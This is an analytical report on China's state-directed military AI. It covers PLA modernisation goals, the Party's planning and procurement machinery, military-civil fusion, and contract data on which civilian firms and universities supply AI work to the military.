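# China's State-Directed Military AI: Central Planning, the Use of Civilian Engineers, and the Claim of Riskier Testing

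## What is China trying to do with military AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are trying to build artificial intelligence into their weapons, command posts and supply lines. Chinese officers call the goal "intelligentised" warfare, meaning war in which AI, networks and unmanned machines do much of the sensing, planning and fighting. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. In these public notices, military units describe what they want to buy and invite bids. PLA units asked for a wide range of software, including tools to recognise submarines by their sound, combine satellite images with video, and swap faces in film footage. It is harder to establish how much of this has reached the troops. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's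 Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that open information about specific AI systems in PLA service was sparse.

### The Party's army

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese government. Its chain of command ends at the Central Military Commission, a Party body chaired by the Party's leader, Xi Jinping. Mao Zedong described this principle as "the party controls the gun", and Xi has reaffirmed it. Within units, military commanders share command with political commissars, officers who represent the Party. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect this shared command to cause confusion and slow reactions in combat, though Party leaders consider it a strength.

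Analysts disagree about how seriously the PLA prepares to fight. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues that it remains focused on upholding Party rule, and that its ability to turn impressive equipment into combat power is far from proven. The US Department of War, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes a force that measures itself against the United States, its "strong enemy". The disagreement matters for AI because a military preparing to fight would want software that speeds up strikes, while one that guards a ruling party would also want software that monitors people. PLA units have requested both kinds, including surveillance and propaganda tools for Tibet, so their requests do not settle the disagreement.

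### Three stages and three dates

Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. Mechanisation means modern weapons in large numbers, such as the aircraft carrier *Fujian*, which began sea trials in May 2024. Informatisation means linking weapons and sensors through digital networks, so that one unit can use what another sees. For example, China's intelligence satellites, more than 500 by the Department of War's count, can find a foreign ship and help a distant missile unit aim at it.

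Intelligentisation means giving AI part of the work of interpreting that information and acting on it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains that this stage builds on the other two because modern weapons, once an army has enough of them, produce more information than people can manage. It also recounts a January 2026 Chinese state television report on tests at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, in which one operator could control more than 200 drones that flew in formation and divided reconnaissance tasks among themselves. The three stages overlap, though. The PLA declared mechanisation complete in 2020, and in the same year the leadership told it to push all three forward together.

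The leadership has set targets for the PLA to "accelerate the integrated development" of the three stages by 2027, "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035, and be a "world-class" force by 2049. Five-year plans cover the steps in between. The published wording contains no figures or named weapons, and the Department of War complains that Beijing obscures what the 2027 goal requires.

Of the three dates, 2027 gets most of the attention abroad. It is the PLA's centenary, and the Department of War takes the date to mean that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, by the end of that year. The former CIA director Bill Burns has said that Xi told his army to be ready by then. However, La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that analysts regard the year as a readiness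 marker, and that US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* reports that in November 2026 the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) still saw steady progress towards readiness despite Xi's purge of commanders.

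### Why AI appeals to this leadership

China is pursuing military AI partly because of what Xi believes about it. Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, whom Desmarais interviewed for *'AI is the key to global power status'* in June 2026, says Xi believes the claim in that headline. Three more specific reasons come from the PLA's weaknesses.

The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, when it fought Vietnam. Chinese commentators call the resulting softness "peace disease". AI offers a partial substitute for combat experience by simulating an enemy in war games, the subject of CNAS's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019). The PLA also trains against "blue forces", units that copy American equipment and tactics, and the US Department of War is almost certain that the PLA is adding AI to its war games. But a simulation is limited to what its makers knew or guessed. Wang and colleagues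 found that PLA authors list scarce data among the obstacles to military AI, and the PLA has little combat data of its own because it has fought no recent battles.

Some of the PLA's AI purchases are meant to address weaknesses among its officers. Blasko, a long-time student of the PLA, points to many articles in China's official military and Party press in which leaders admit serious shortcomings in command. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA values AI decision support systems partly as a way to compensate for a weak officer corps. These systems sort information, identify targets or propose options for a commander, who makes the decision. Stokes thought it unclear in 2024 whether the Party would trust them. Nobody can fully explain or predict the output of a modern AI model, which ought to worry a Party obsessed with control, but the Party may also find a programmable machine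 easier to trust than a general.

The last reason is American strength at sea and in space. US submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones, and Jones and colleagues call submarine warfare, including hunting enemy submarines, the Chinese navy's Achilles' heel. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's efforts to narrow the American lead under water. The requests that Probasco and colleagues read fit this concern. PLA units wanted AI to identify submarines in sonar data, build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and improve torpedo homing. Other notices sought algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, which would help the PLA track and possibly attack it.

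### Systems destruction warfare

These purchases make more sense alongside systems destruction warfare, the PLA's theory of how to beat a stronger enemy. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) sets out the theory from Chinese military texts. PLA theorists see a modern military as a system of sensors, command posts, weapons and supplies that depend on one another through networks. They believe the way to win is to stop that system working, so that the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" even if most of its ships and aircraft are intact.

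An American aircraft carrier sailing to Taiwan's aid would be difficult to sink, but it would need satellites to locate Chinese ships, radar aircraft to detect missiles, and orders from headquarters. Engstrom found four kinds of target in the Chinese literature, and each applies here. The PLA could jam the satellite link to interrupt the flow of information, shoot down the radar aircraft to remove an essential function, or hit the relay stations and command posts that hold the network together. It could also disrupt the timing of American operations, so that a correct order arrives after the target has moved.

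AI is meant to find these weak points while everything is moving because, as Stokes puts it, the sensing and processing must happen at a speed that only computers can match. Two officers of a PLA air defence brigade have described a system they would like, which works much like a taxi app. Wang and colleagues translate their term for it as an "order-dispatch" model. Software would post a live list of targets, compare the weapons within reach and the damage each would probably do, and assign the job, so headquarters would not decide in advance which weapon will hit what. The software would then complete the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

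That passage describes a goal, and Engstrom warned in 2018 that many of the capabilities in the literature were aspirational. His account still broadly applies. Wuthnow's 2026 slides for the US National Defense University list systems destruction warfare among the PLA's core concepts and cite Engstrom for it. Wang and colleagues thought the AI systems of late 2025 were well suited to finding and classifying targets but too brittle for many tactical decisions. The PLA must also keep its own networks running while it attacks an enemy's, and PLA writers worry about data links that fail under jamming.

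### How much a person controls

Arguments about military AI are often about how much humans still decide. One drone can illustrate the whole range of human control. Suppose a unit sends a small drone carrying a camera and an explosive charge to destroy a radar truck.

In the simplest version, a pilot steers the drone by radio, spots the truck through the camera and flies the drone into it. A somewhat more capable drone flies itself to the search area, but the pilot still looks for the truck and orders the attack. In a third version, onboard software examines the video and marks one vehicle as a probable radar truck. The drone attacks only after the pilot checks the picture and approves. This is called having a human "in the loop" because a person must approve each attack.

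If the engineers change the program so that the drone attacks the marked vehicle unless the pilot presses a stop button, the human is "on the loop", able to supervise and stop the attack but no longer needed for it. If they remove the button, the human is "out of the loop". In both cases the drone is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. An enemy can turn the first case into the second by jamming the radio link, which disables the stop button.

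These distinctions are harder to maintain with large numbers of drones. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another and are not steered individually. If a single operator had to approve attacks by 200 drones and looked at each picture for ten seconds, the approvals would take more than half an hour. The operator could approve them faster, but at some point would no longer really be checking.

The drone looks the same in every version because only the software differs. When Chinese television presented drones as AI-enabled at the 2025 Victory Parade in Beijing, Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher who worked on the study of requests for proposal, asked whether that meant choosing targets or only navigating to a location, which the broadcast did not make clear.

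### Three claims, and the evidence for them

Accounts of Chinese military AI tend to merge three claims. The first is that central planning drives the effort, with the Party deciding what it wants and the armed forces, state companies and laboratories delivering it. The second is that the country has mobilised its engineers, including those in private firms and universities. People who make this claim usually cite military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and defence industry, research and infrastructure so that each serves the other, although Stokes calls its scope ambiguous in practice. The third and most alarming claim is that Beijing tests systems that Western militaries consider too risky.

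The claims that China plans military AI centrally, uses civilian engineers and tests more riskily are separate, and any of them could be true without the others. The state can have a plan that firms ignore, and engineers may take military work for the money rather than at the state's direction. The claim about risk needs evidence of both what China tests and what Western forces decline to test. It also matters whether a system is still being tested or has been fielded, meaning delivered to operational units.

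Each kind of evidence is flawed. Official documents and speeches show what leaders want people to hear. Researchers at CSET, Bresnick's centre at Georgetown, call high-level plans "poor indicators" of what happens in practice, and the PLA's most important strategy document, its military strategic guidelines, is secret. Articles by PLA officers and engineers are more detailed, but Wang and colleagues, who read more than 100 of them, caution that journals may not reflect what units do.

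Tenders, meaning requests for proposal and the contract notices that follow them, are more concrete because a unit has money to spend. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains no classified documents and no request for a major weapon. Most budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The notices have since gone offline and the researchers withheld references to individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check their reading. A request also shows only that somebody wanted something. Patents have a similar weakness, because an inventor can claim an idea that may never have worked or found a military buyer.

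State television shows real machines, but the broadcaster chooses the conditions. Bresnick gives almost no weight to videos of Chinese "robot dogs" because a person off screen may be steering them. O'Donnell adds that drone swarms suit public displays because they look impressive and seldom fail in public.

Foreign intelligence reports draw on exclusive sources that readers cannot inspect. The Department of War uses "probably" and "likely" throughout its reports, often where public evidence is lacking. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, so there is little reason for it to dwell on Chinese projects that failed. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, accuses those who produce high estimates of Chinese military spending of exaggerating the threat. The PLA's own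 leaders may also be poorly informed, since Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption in the force.

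## Who decides, and how does a plan become a programme?

Xi Jinping and a small circle of Party leaders set the PLA's direction, and a chain of Party offices, military departments and state companies turns it into contracts. Outsiders can see both ends of this chain fairly well, because the leadership publishes its five-year plans and PLA units have posted thousands of small tenders online. They see much less of the middle, where officers choose projects and divide the money. One priority in the 2026–30 plan, to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces", shows how the steps are meant to connect.

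### From the Party leadership to the tender

A five-year plan starts inside the Party. Marcrum (2026), in *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, traces the preliminary research for the current plan to March 2024, two years before its adoption. The drafting is secret, and the public saw nothing until October 2025, when the Party's Central Committee approved a set of recommendations. The final Outline is twice as long as the recommendations and copies much of their wording. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, submitted the draft to the national legislature on 5 March 2026. The legislature approved it a week later.

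施 and 孙 (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, describe this last step in *伟大征程|奋进“十五五”，阔步新征程* as the Party's position becoming the will of the state through legal procedure. The legislators had little left to decide. *Slowing economy, tricky external ties* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the same session passed the government's annual work report with one vote against and two abstentions.

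It is unclear who first proposed the line on unmanned forces. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, thinks the military probably wrote most of the defence passages in the recommendations, while local governments and companies were behind some later additions on sharing resources with civilians. This is plausible, but Tang infers it from comparing drafts, not from any record of who wrote them.

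The Central Military Commission then has to turn the priority into military programmes. Xi has the final say there under what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, and he has fewer senior officers around him than before. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) notes that after the expulsion of 16 senior officers in October 2026, Zhang Shengmin is the only serving general on the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people. The PLA also draws up its own five-year plan, which it does not publish.

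Xi reorganised the Central Military Commission's purchasing bodies in 2016. He broke up the General Armaments Department, which had run research, development and buying and was prone to corruption (Liao and Arostegui, 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*). Much of its work went to a new Equipment Development Department. The military's Science and Technology Commission began reporting directly to the Central Military Commission and gained more authority over defence research. The services, such as the navy and the air force, run their own acquisition programmes.

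PLA regulations divide the work in a similar way. The Central Military Commission takes overall charge, the joint theatre commands concentrate on fighting, and the services develop their own forces, according to a summary by the Indian research centre CCAS of a report in the military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. The navy's structure fits this division. Its national headquarters has an Equipment Department with a planning bureau, whereas its theatre headquarters have only a general support department, according to the organisational history *PLA Navy Equipment Department & Support Department*.

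Officially, each project moves through a cycle of requirements, planning, budgeting, execution and assessment, according to Tang's summary of a 2022 *PLA Daily* article. For example, if a theatre command reported that its reconnaissance drones lose contact when an enemy jams them, planners would weigh that need against others and set aside money, a service would order a better data link, and assessors would check whether it worked. Too little information is public to follow a real drone through all five stages. The requirements stage may work poorly, since the 2026 plan is the first under Xi to promise to improve how the military submits its requirements.

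Large orders mostly go to ten state-owned conglomerates and their subsidiaries, including the Aviation Industry Corporation of China and China Electronics Technology Group. Their executives hold vice-ministerial rank, which gives them influence over the officials who buy from them. Liao and Arostegui say that, as a result, contracts often have vague specifications, weak performance benchmarks and flexible delivery dates. Key projects normally have three years for development and general projects have two, but the authorities publish almost nothing about how companies carry out their contracts.

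Smaller purchases are easier to follow. Xinhua's *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less* (2015) covers the first open competition on the PLA's weapons procurement website, in which more than 20 bidders sought to supply containers, protective masks, lighting and similar goods worth about 90 million yuan. Zhou reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Equipment Development Department later put more than 2,000 projects online and invited private companies to take part in research worth an estimated 6 billion yuan.

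By 2023 and 2024, the notices included requests for advanced software. Probasco and colleagues found one for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. That notice resembles the 2026 plan's line on unmanned, intelligent forces, but the PLA published it more than a year before the legislature adopted the plan, so the leadership was at least partly endorsing work already under way. An official document linking a specific AI tender to a specific line in a plan would settle which came first, but the published tenders and plans contain no such link.

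### One line that became a programme

More of the steps from plan to programme are public for defence education, a less sensitive part of the same plan. The chapter on joint military and civilian work ends with a promise to raise public awareness of national defence. In November 2026, eight months after the plan was adopted, the Party's Publicity Department and the Central Military Commission's defence mobilisation department issued a five-year plan for defence education. Xinhua's *China to harness new technologies in national defense education* (2026) links the education plan to the national plan and reports that it has targets for 2030 and seven areas of work.

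UA.News' *China unveils AI-based defence education plan through 2030*, which draws on the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the new plan includes datasets for training models, support for a large foundation model for the defence sector, and a youth competition with intelligent unmanned systems. A single vague sentence has become a list of tasks, for which a Party office and a military office are jointly responsible. The authorities have not released the plan's full text, although it is largely a programme for schools and the public, so outsiders can expect to see far less of a programme for attack drones.

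### What the main texts contain on AI

The State Council published China's national AI plan in July 2017. The plan set goals for China to keep level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it concerns industry, research and education. A short military passage calls for two-way transfer between civilian and military research, and for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. The State Council does not command the PLA, so it could use the plan to instruct ministries to help the military but not to tell the military what to buy.

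The government's defence white paper of July 2019 was more cautious. It described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and acknowledged that the PLA had not yet completed mechanisation. A white paper is partly a message to foreign governments, and this one contained no AI programme, target or budget.

AI Plus, a newer initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) lists the sectors as industry, agriculture, healthcare, education, transport and public services, but not defence. The PLA could still benefit, because a factory inspection model or a logistics agent has military uses, but AI Plus is weak evidence of a military programme.

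The 15th Five-Year Plan is the most useful of these documents. Part 15 (chapters 55 and 56) is devoted to defence. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, includes both chapters in full.

Chapter 55 covers the armed forces. It starts with strategic deterrence, then turns to "new-domain" forces, which operate in areas such as space, cyberspace and the deep sea. The drafters wanted these forces to grow in scale, be ready for combat and work together as a system. Unmanned and intelligent forces come next, along with the means to counter an enemy's. The drafters also committed to developing the military's data resources and its "network information system", the digital links between sensors, commanders and weapons, "so as to develop an intelligent military system". Treating data and networks as the basis for that system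 makes technical sense, because AI that recommends targets depends on the quality of the data it receives.

Chapter 56 promises better channels for the PLA to adopt advanced civilian technology, shared standards, and major infrastructure that meets defence requirements. This is the policy of military-civil fusion, although the chapter does not use that phrase.

Tang compared Part 15 with the equivalent passages in the two previous plans, both of which also date from Xi's time in power, and found several additions:

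| Subject | New in the 2026–30 plan |
|---|---|
| Forces | Unmanned and intelligent warfare; upgrades to conventional forces |
| Information | Development of data resources; an "intelligent military system" |
| Management | A separate section on military governance, with strategic management and budget reform |
| Civilian technology | "Green channels", or fast routes, for civilian technology to enter military use |
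| Civil-military planning | Submission of military requirements; protection of critical targets |

The change in direction is smaller than it might appear from the table, because the previous plan, from 2021, already called for faster development of intelligentised weapons. The new plan treats AI less as a feature of individual weapons and more as a property of the whole force, which also needs data, networks and management.

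Part 15 is also unusually vague, with no project list and no figures. 施 and 孙 count 20 main indicators and 109 major projects in the whole plan, and the section on domestic security just before Part 15 includes a box that names individual gas storage sites. The planners may have kept the military figures for a secret document or left them open. Readers of the published plan cannot tell which, so they cannot use it to judge in 2030 whether the PLA succeeded.

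### The Politburo session of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the Politburo held a study session on military modernisation. In these sessions China's top leaders hear a lecture, discuss it and then listen to Xi. Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture and made suggestions, but Xinhua did not report what they were. The session is one of the few public examples of military planners advising the Party leadership directly.

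In Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi called for greater military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for better development and use of the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". This repeats the language of the March plan. Xi urged his army to meet its 2027 goals on time, but he spoke of establishing an intelligent military "gradually" and did not suggest that it would be ready by then.

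Xi also asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". The Chinese phrase, 实战化检验评估, means checking and assessing under conditions close to real combat. It is broader than the English term "test and evaluation", which usually refers to the checks a military makes before it issues a system, so a Western reader could take the translation to mean weapons trials. Xi used the phrase between remarks on integrating combat capabilities and on training, and he may have meant trials of individual AI systems, exercises involving whole units, or both. Neither the Chinese nor the English version includes a request for the PLA to accept more risk in its tests.

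Xi was stricter about money and management. He wanted the fight against corruption to continue and a better supervision system for major projects, so that everything the military built met a minimum standard of quality, capability and integrity. On 7 March he had similarly told military delegates to the legislature to watch the flow of funds, the exercise of power and quality control. 梅 (2026), who covered that speech for Xinhua, also reported a line that development must be conditional on supervision. Xi's repetition of the demand within five months suggests he did not assume that his instructions would automatically produce good equipment.

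Only the Chinese version of the July report, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), includes Xi's remarks on civilian bodies. He wanted military and civilian authorities to have clear duties, cooperate closely and follow orderly rules, which is almost the wording of chapter 56. He then told central Party and government departments, and local Party committees and governments, to strongly support the armed forces. Xinhua may simply have shortened the text for foreign readers, but this passage is the part of the speech most relevant to how far Xi's orders reach, because he was asking for help from people outside the PLA's chain of command.

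### The reorganisations of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Party also created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which moved major research decisions out of the Ministry of Science and Technology and closer to Xi. The commission decides the country's strategic research tasks and major projects, and coordinates military and civilian work in science and technology. It is separate from the military's Science and Technology Commission. The ministry, which the same reform cut back, does the new commission's office work and carries out its decisions. The commission publishes little about its deliberations, so its effect on any particular military AI project has to be inferred.

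The second change was inside the PLA, where Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. He had set it up at the end of 2015 to combine space, cyber and electronic warfare. The Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force replaced it, and all three answer directly to the Central Military Commission. The Information Support Force matters most for AI because Xi gave it a central part in building and using the network information system, on which the 2026 plan bases its "intelligent military system". It would be the natural body to connect sensors and weapons across the services. It is not public whether it also chooses the AI software that runs on those networks.

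Scrapping a force after little more than eight years shows that Xi can reorganise the PLA at will, and suggests that his earlier design had disappointed him.

### The whole-nation system and the money

Chinese leaders call their method for solving hard technological problems the "new whole-nation system". Under the old version, which China used to build its atomic bomb and first satellite, the state chose a goal, ordered institutes and factories to work on it, and gave it priority over other needs. In the new version the state still picks the strategic targets and concentrates money and people on them, but it also relies on markets and on companies with their own customers and investors. In January 2026 Xi again called for a "whole-of-nation" approach, urging officials to use it to break the bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition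 but warns against idle capacity* (2026).

The defence budget is the most visible source of money for military AI. Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), about a third of the American budget. That figure covers central government spending, while the Straits Times gives a national total of 1.94 trillion yuan, up 6.9 per cent. The 7 per cent rise in the central figure was the smallest since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026).

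The budget shows where AI stands among the leadership's priorities, but not how much it receives. Xinhua's *Military deputies discuss Xi's speech at annual legislative session* (2026) lists four uses for the extra money named by a military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang. The first was the integrated development of mechanisation, informatisation and "smart technologies". *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点* (郭, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that intelligentisation had never before appeared among the stated purposes of defence spending. Zhang Junshe, a military expert interviewed for the article, said China's work on intelligentisation had only just begun.

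Zhang Xiaogang gave no amounts for the four uses he listed. The 2019 white paper broke down defence spending for 2017, when equipment took about 41 per cent. If that share still held, equipment would receive roughly 785 billion yuan in 2026. The 2017 figures did not list AI separately, and much AI spending would be hard to isolate because the price of a drone, for example, includes its software.

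Other public money reaches AI developers outside the defence budget. The government set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund in 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, and a national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion. Both are industrial funds, not military spending, though the companies they take stakes in might later sell to the PLA.

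Local governments also offer subsidies. Liao and Arostegui count more than 30 industrial demonstration bases by 2022 where civilian companies entering the defence supply chain could get tax incentives, subsidies and infrastructure. A small AI company might therefore rent cheap space from a city, receive investment from a state fund and win a short PLA contract, each approved by a different official who need not know about the other two.

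### How much of this is command?

China sets its military goals centrally, but its companies and provinces pursue them in a less centralised way. Xi's control is strongest inside the PLA, where he appoints commanders and can abolish whole forces. The PLA can also make smaller changes quickly, since it can order its own schools to change what they teach. Morris and colleagues report that seven months after the legislature adopted the plan, the Ministry of National Defence announced new and reorganised military colleges, including some for unmanned and intelligent engineering.

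State arms companies are harder to direct. The Central Military Commission can demand an intelligent drone, but it depends on a handful of suppliers that know more than it does about cost and feasibility, and whose managers have political standing of their own. Its orders to them are therefore closer to negotiations. The military keeps representatives in factories to oversee contracts, but Liao and Arostegui find that staff shortages pushed the PLA to hire civilians for this work. By 2022 civilians made up roughly 80 per cent of the representatives, and many had little grasp of military procedures.

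For provinces and private companies, the plan works mainly as a signal. Its drafters say it sets out the state's intentions and the priorities for government work, and provides "guidance and regulation" for everyone else. Marcrum explains that ministries, provinces and cities then write their own plans to fit it. Provincial leaders who want promotion have good reason to back whatever Xi has praised. This can produce a great deal of activity that nobody in Beijing ordered in detail.

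Earlier waves of local data-centre building left China with idle computing power that the authorities have since tried to sell off, according to TechRadar. In January 2026 Xi, while calling for a national effort on AI, warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told them to suit their projects to local conditions. He had to restrain provincial officials because they were competing to satisfy him, rather than simply carrying out orders that he could change.

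People can respond to signals superficially. Tang takes the repetition of military policies from one plan to the next as a sign that earlier efforts fell short. A draft law on military-civil fusion has circulated since 2018 but has not been published, so some of the most important rules for cooperation between companies and the military still lack a firm legal basis.

Tang thinks the new plan may do better because the leadership has matched it with specific regulations. The rules on military theory that took effect in March 2026, for example, include annual plans, organisational procedures and measures of how much the work contributes to combat effectiveness. Tang also expects the purges of senior officers to discourage others from ignoring instructions. Liao and Arostegui are more doubtful. They argue that campaigns for loyalty and against corruption discourage the risk-taking and professional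 independence that a military needs to innovate. They also argue that the PLA already has plenty of rules but no outside body strong enough to enforce them.

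## How do civilian firms and universities come to work for the military?

Most civilian firms and universities in the PLA's public contract records got their work by bidding for it, and the contracts are usually small. Some also have long-running agreements with state arms companies. A few of China's best-known AI developers may have no agreement with the military, because the PLA can download their models for free. Military-civil fusion, the policy that encourages civilians to take part, is much older than the current interest in AI.

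### From Deng's factories to Xi's national strategy

Deng Xiaoping's policy of civil-military integration, which began in 1978, was largely meant to help the civilian economy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* that it encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods and dual-use goods, which both soldiers and civilians can use. A factory that made gun parts might also make motorcycles, for example, which would give it more customers and spread its costs.

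Hu Jintao introduced "military-civil fusion" (军民融合) at the Party congress of 2007. Its Chinese name differs by one character from that of the earlier policy, "military-civil combination" (军民结合), but the emphasis moved towards what civilians could do for the military. Officials under Hu studied how other countries, including the United States, combined their military and civilian sectors. Xi made fusion a national strategy in March 2015 and included it in the five-year plan for 2016–20. Early in his rule the Party also called for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research, production and maintenance, and since 2013 the authorities have introduced reforms to let more of them compete.

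Xi's stated aim is an "integrated national strategic system". Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of the Chinese defence industry whom McFaul and colleagues cite, argues that this goes further than adapting civilian products for soldiers. The state would pool civilian and military resources to create technology that serves both from the start. For example, an engineer would design a satellite navigation receiver for both lorries and missiles, instead of developing it for lorries and later selling a modified version to the army.

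Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and think the goals have stayed the same. The 2026 five-year plan fits that view, since it keeps the policy but leaves out the name. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", kept under Section 1260H of a US defence law, covers contributors to military-civil fusion as well as firms that the PLA owns. A company that Chinese officials praised for its part in fusion could therefore lose American business. That may be why officials use the phrase less, but this is a guess. Disagreement within China is another possible reason, since a draft law on fusion has circulated since 2018 without being published.

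### The ways in

Suppose a PLA unit advertises for software that spots vehicles in drone video. A small company in Chengdu that sells something similar can bid. If it wins, the unit publishes a notice with the project's name, the winner, up to three of the bidders, and usually the price. A unit can also skip the competition and announce that it will buy from a single supplier.

McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that completes a public contract can gain access to others that the PLA never advertises. The first contract may therefore be worth more to the firm than its price. Military work can also be more profitable than civilian work, where more companies compete on price.

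Before it does sensitive work, the company generally has to pass a secrecy review and an inspection of its finances and quality control to qualify as a supplier. It needs a further licence to make certain weapons. State conglomerates have staff for this, but at a company with 20 employees, the paperwork might take up much of the manager's year. Once registered, the company can receive government subsidies and tell other customers that the military trusts it. It is still hard to get into the largest projects, because historically only state arms companies could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually gave those to a chosen supplier.

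McFaul and colleagues describe the drone maker Sichuan Tengden as one of the first known companies outside the state sector to supply the PLA with a complete weapon system. Tengden sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The researchers count Tengden as a nontraditional vendor, meaning a supplier that does not report state ownership. However, a former deputy chief engineer of a state aircraft design institute in Chengdu, who had helped design the J-10 fighter, founded the company in 2016, and the provincial-level governments of Fujian and Guangxi later made large investments in it.

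Universities more often start working for the military through cooperation agreements and laboratories. An agreement allows an arms company to take a problem directly to a research group without advertising it. Tsinghua University, for example, has signed strategic cooperation agreements with two state missile and space conglomerates. Much of this activity does not appear in the tenders. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works closely with the PLA, hosts a national engineering centre for drones, but the centre itself does not appear in the AI-related award notices for 2023 and 2024.

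Shared standards could make civilian AI much easier to adapt for military use. If military and civilian drones used the same connectors and video formats, the Chengdu company could sell the PLA nearly the same software that it sells to a power company for inspecting cables. Otherwise, it has to write and test a second version just for the PLA. The 2026 plan promises shared standards but does not name any or set a date, so progress is hard to judge.

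### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues provide the best public evidence on who gets this work. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices published between January 2023 and December 2024, most of them from PLA units and a few from state arms companies. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers then examined the 338 organisations that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent companies' totals, and sorted them into three groups based on what each reported about itself.

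| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Value of priced contracts | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

(The two counts for state-owned enterprises follow from the study's other figures.)

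Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations and won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received about 63 per cent of the money. Someone could cite these figures to argue either that private firms are transforming the Chinese arms industry or that the old state companies still run it.

Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state arms conglomerates or research bodies with long-standing defence ties. They included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation, and three of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do much of their research for the military. China Electronics Technology Group won the most contracts of any state company, with 90 from 155 bids.

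Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, reached 20 contracts. Its work for the PLA includes speech processing and translation. It belonged to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that has helped the Chinese state monitor people in Xinjiang and Tibet, until iFlytek sold its shares in 2021. The new owners included iFlytek executives, so the sale may not have separated the two companies much. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors they classify as nontraditional almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

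Most of these vendors are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum that shareholders have committed to invest), all but six were nontraditional vendors. The researchers did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, so the three-quarters figure covers only repeat winners. If those organisations are also mostly private, the private share of the contracts is larger than the table suggests.

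### How much money is involved

The sums are small. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 include a price, and these total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That would pay a team of engineers for some months, which fits the short deadlines that Probasco and colleagues found in the requests for proposal. The total averages $268 million a year over two years, about a thousandth of China's 2026 defence budget.

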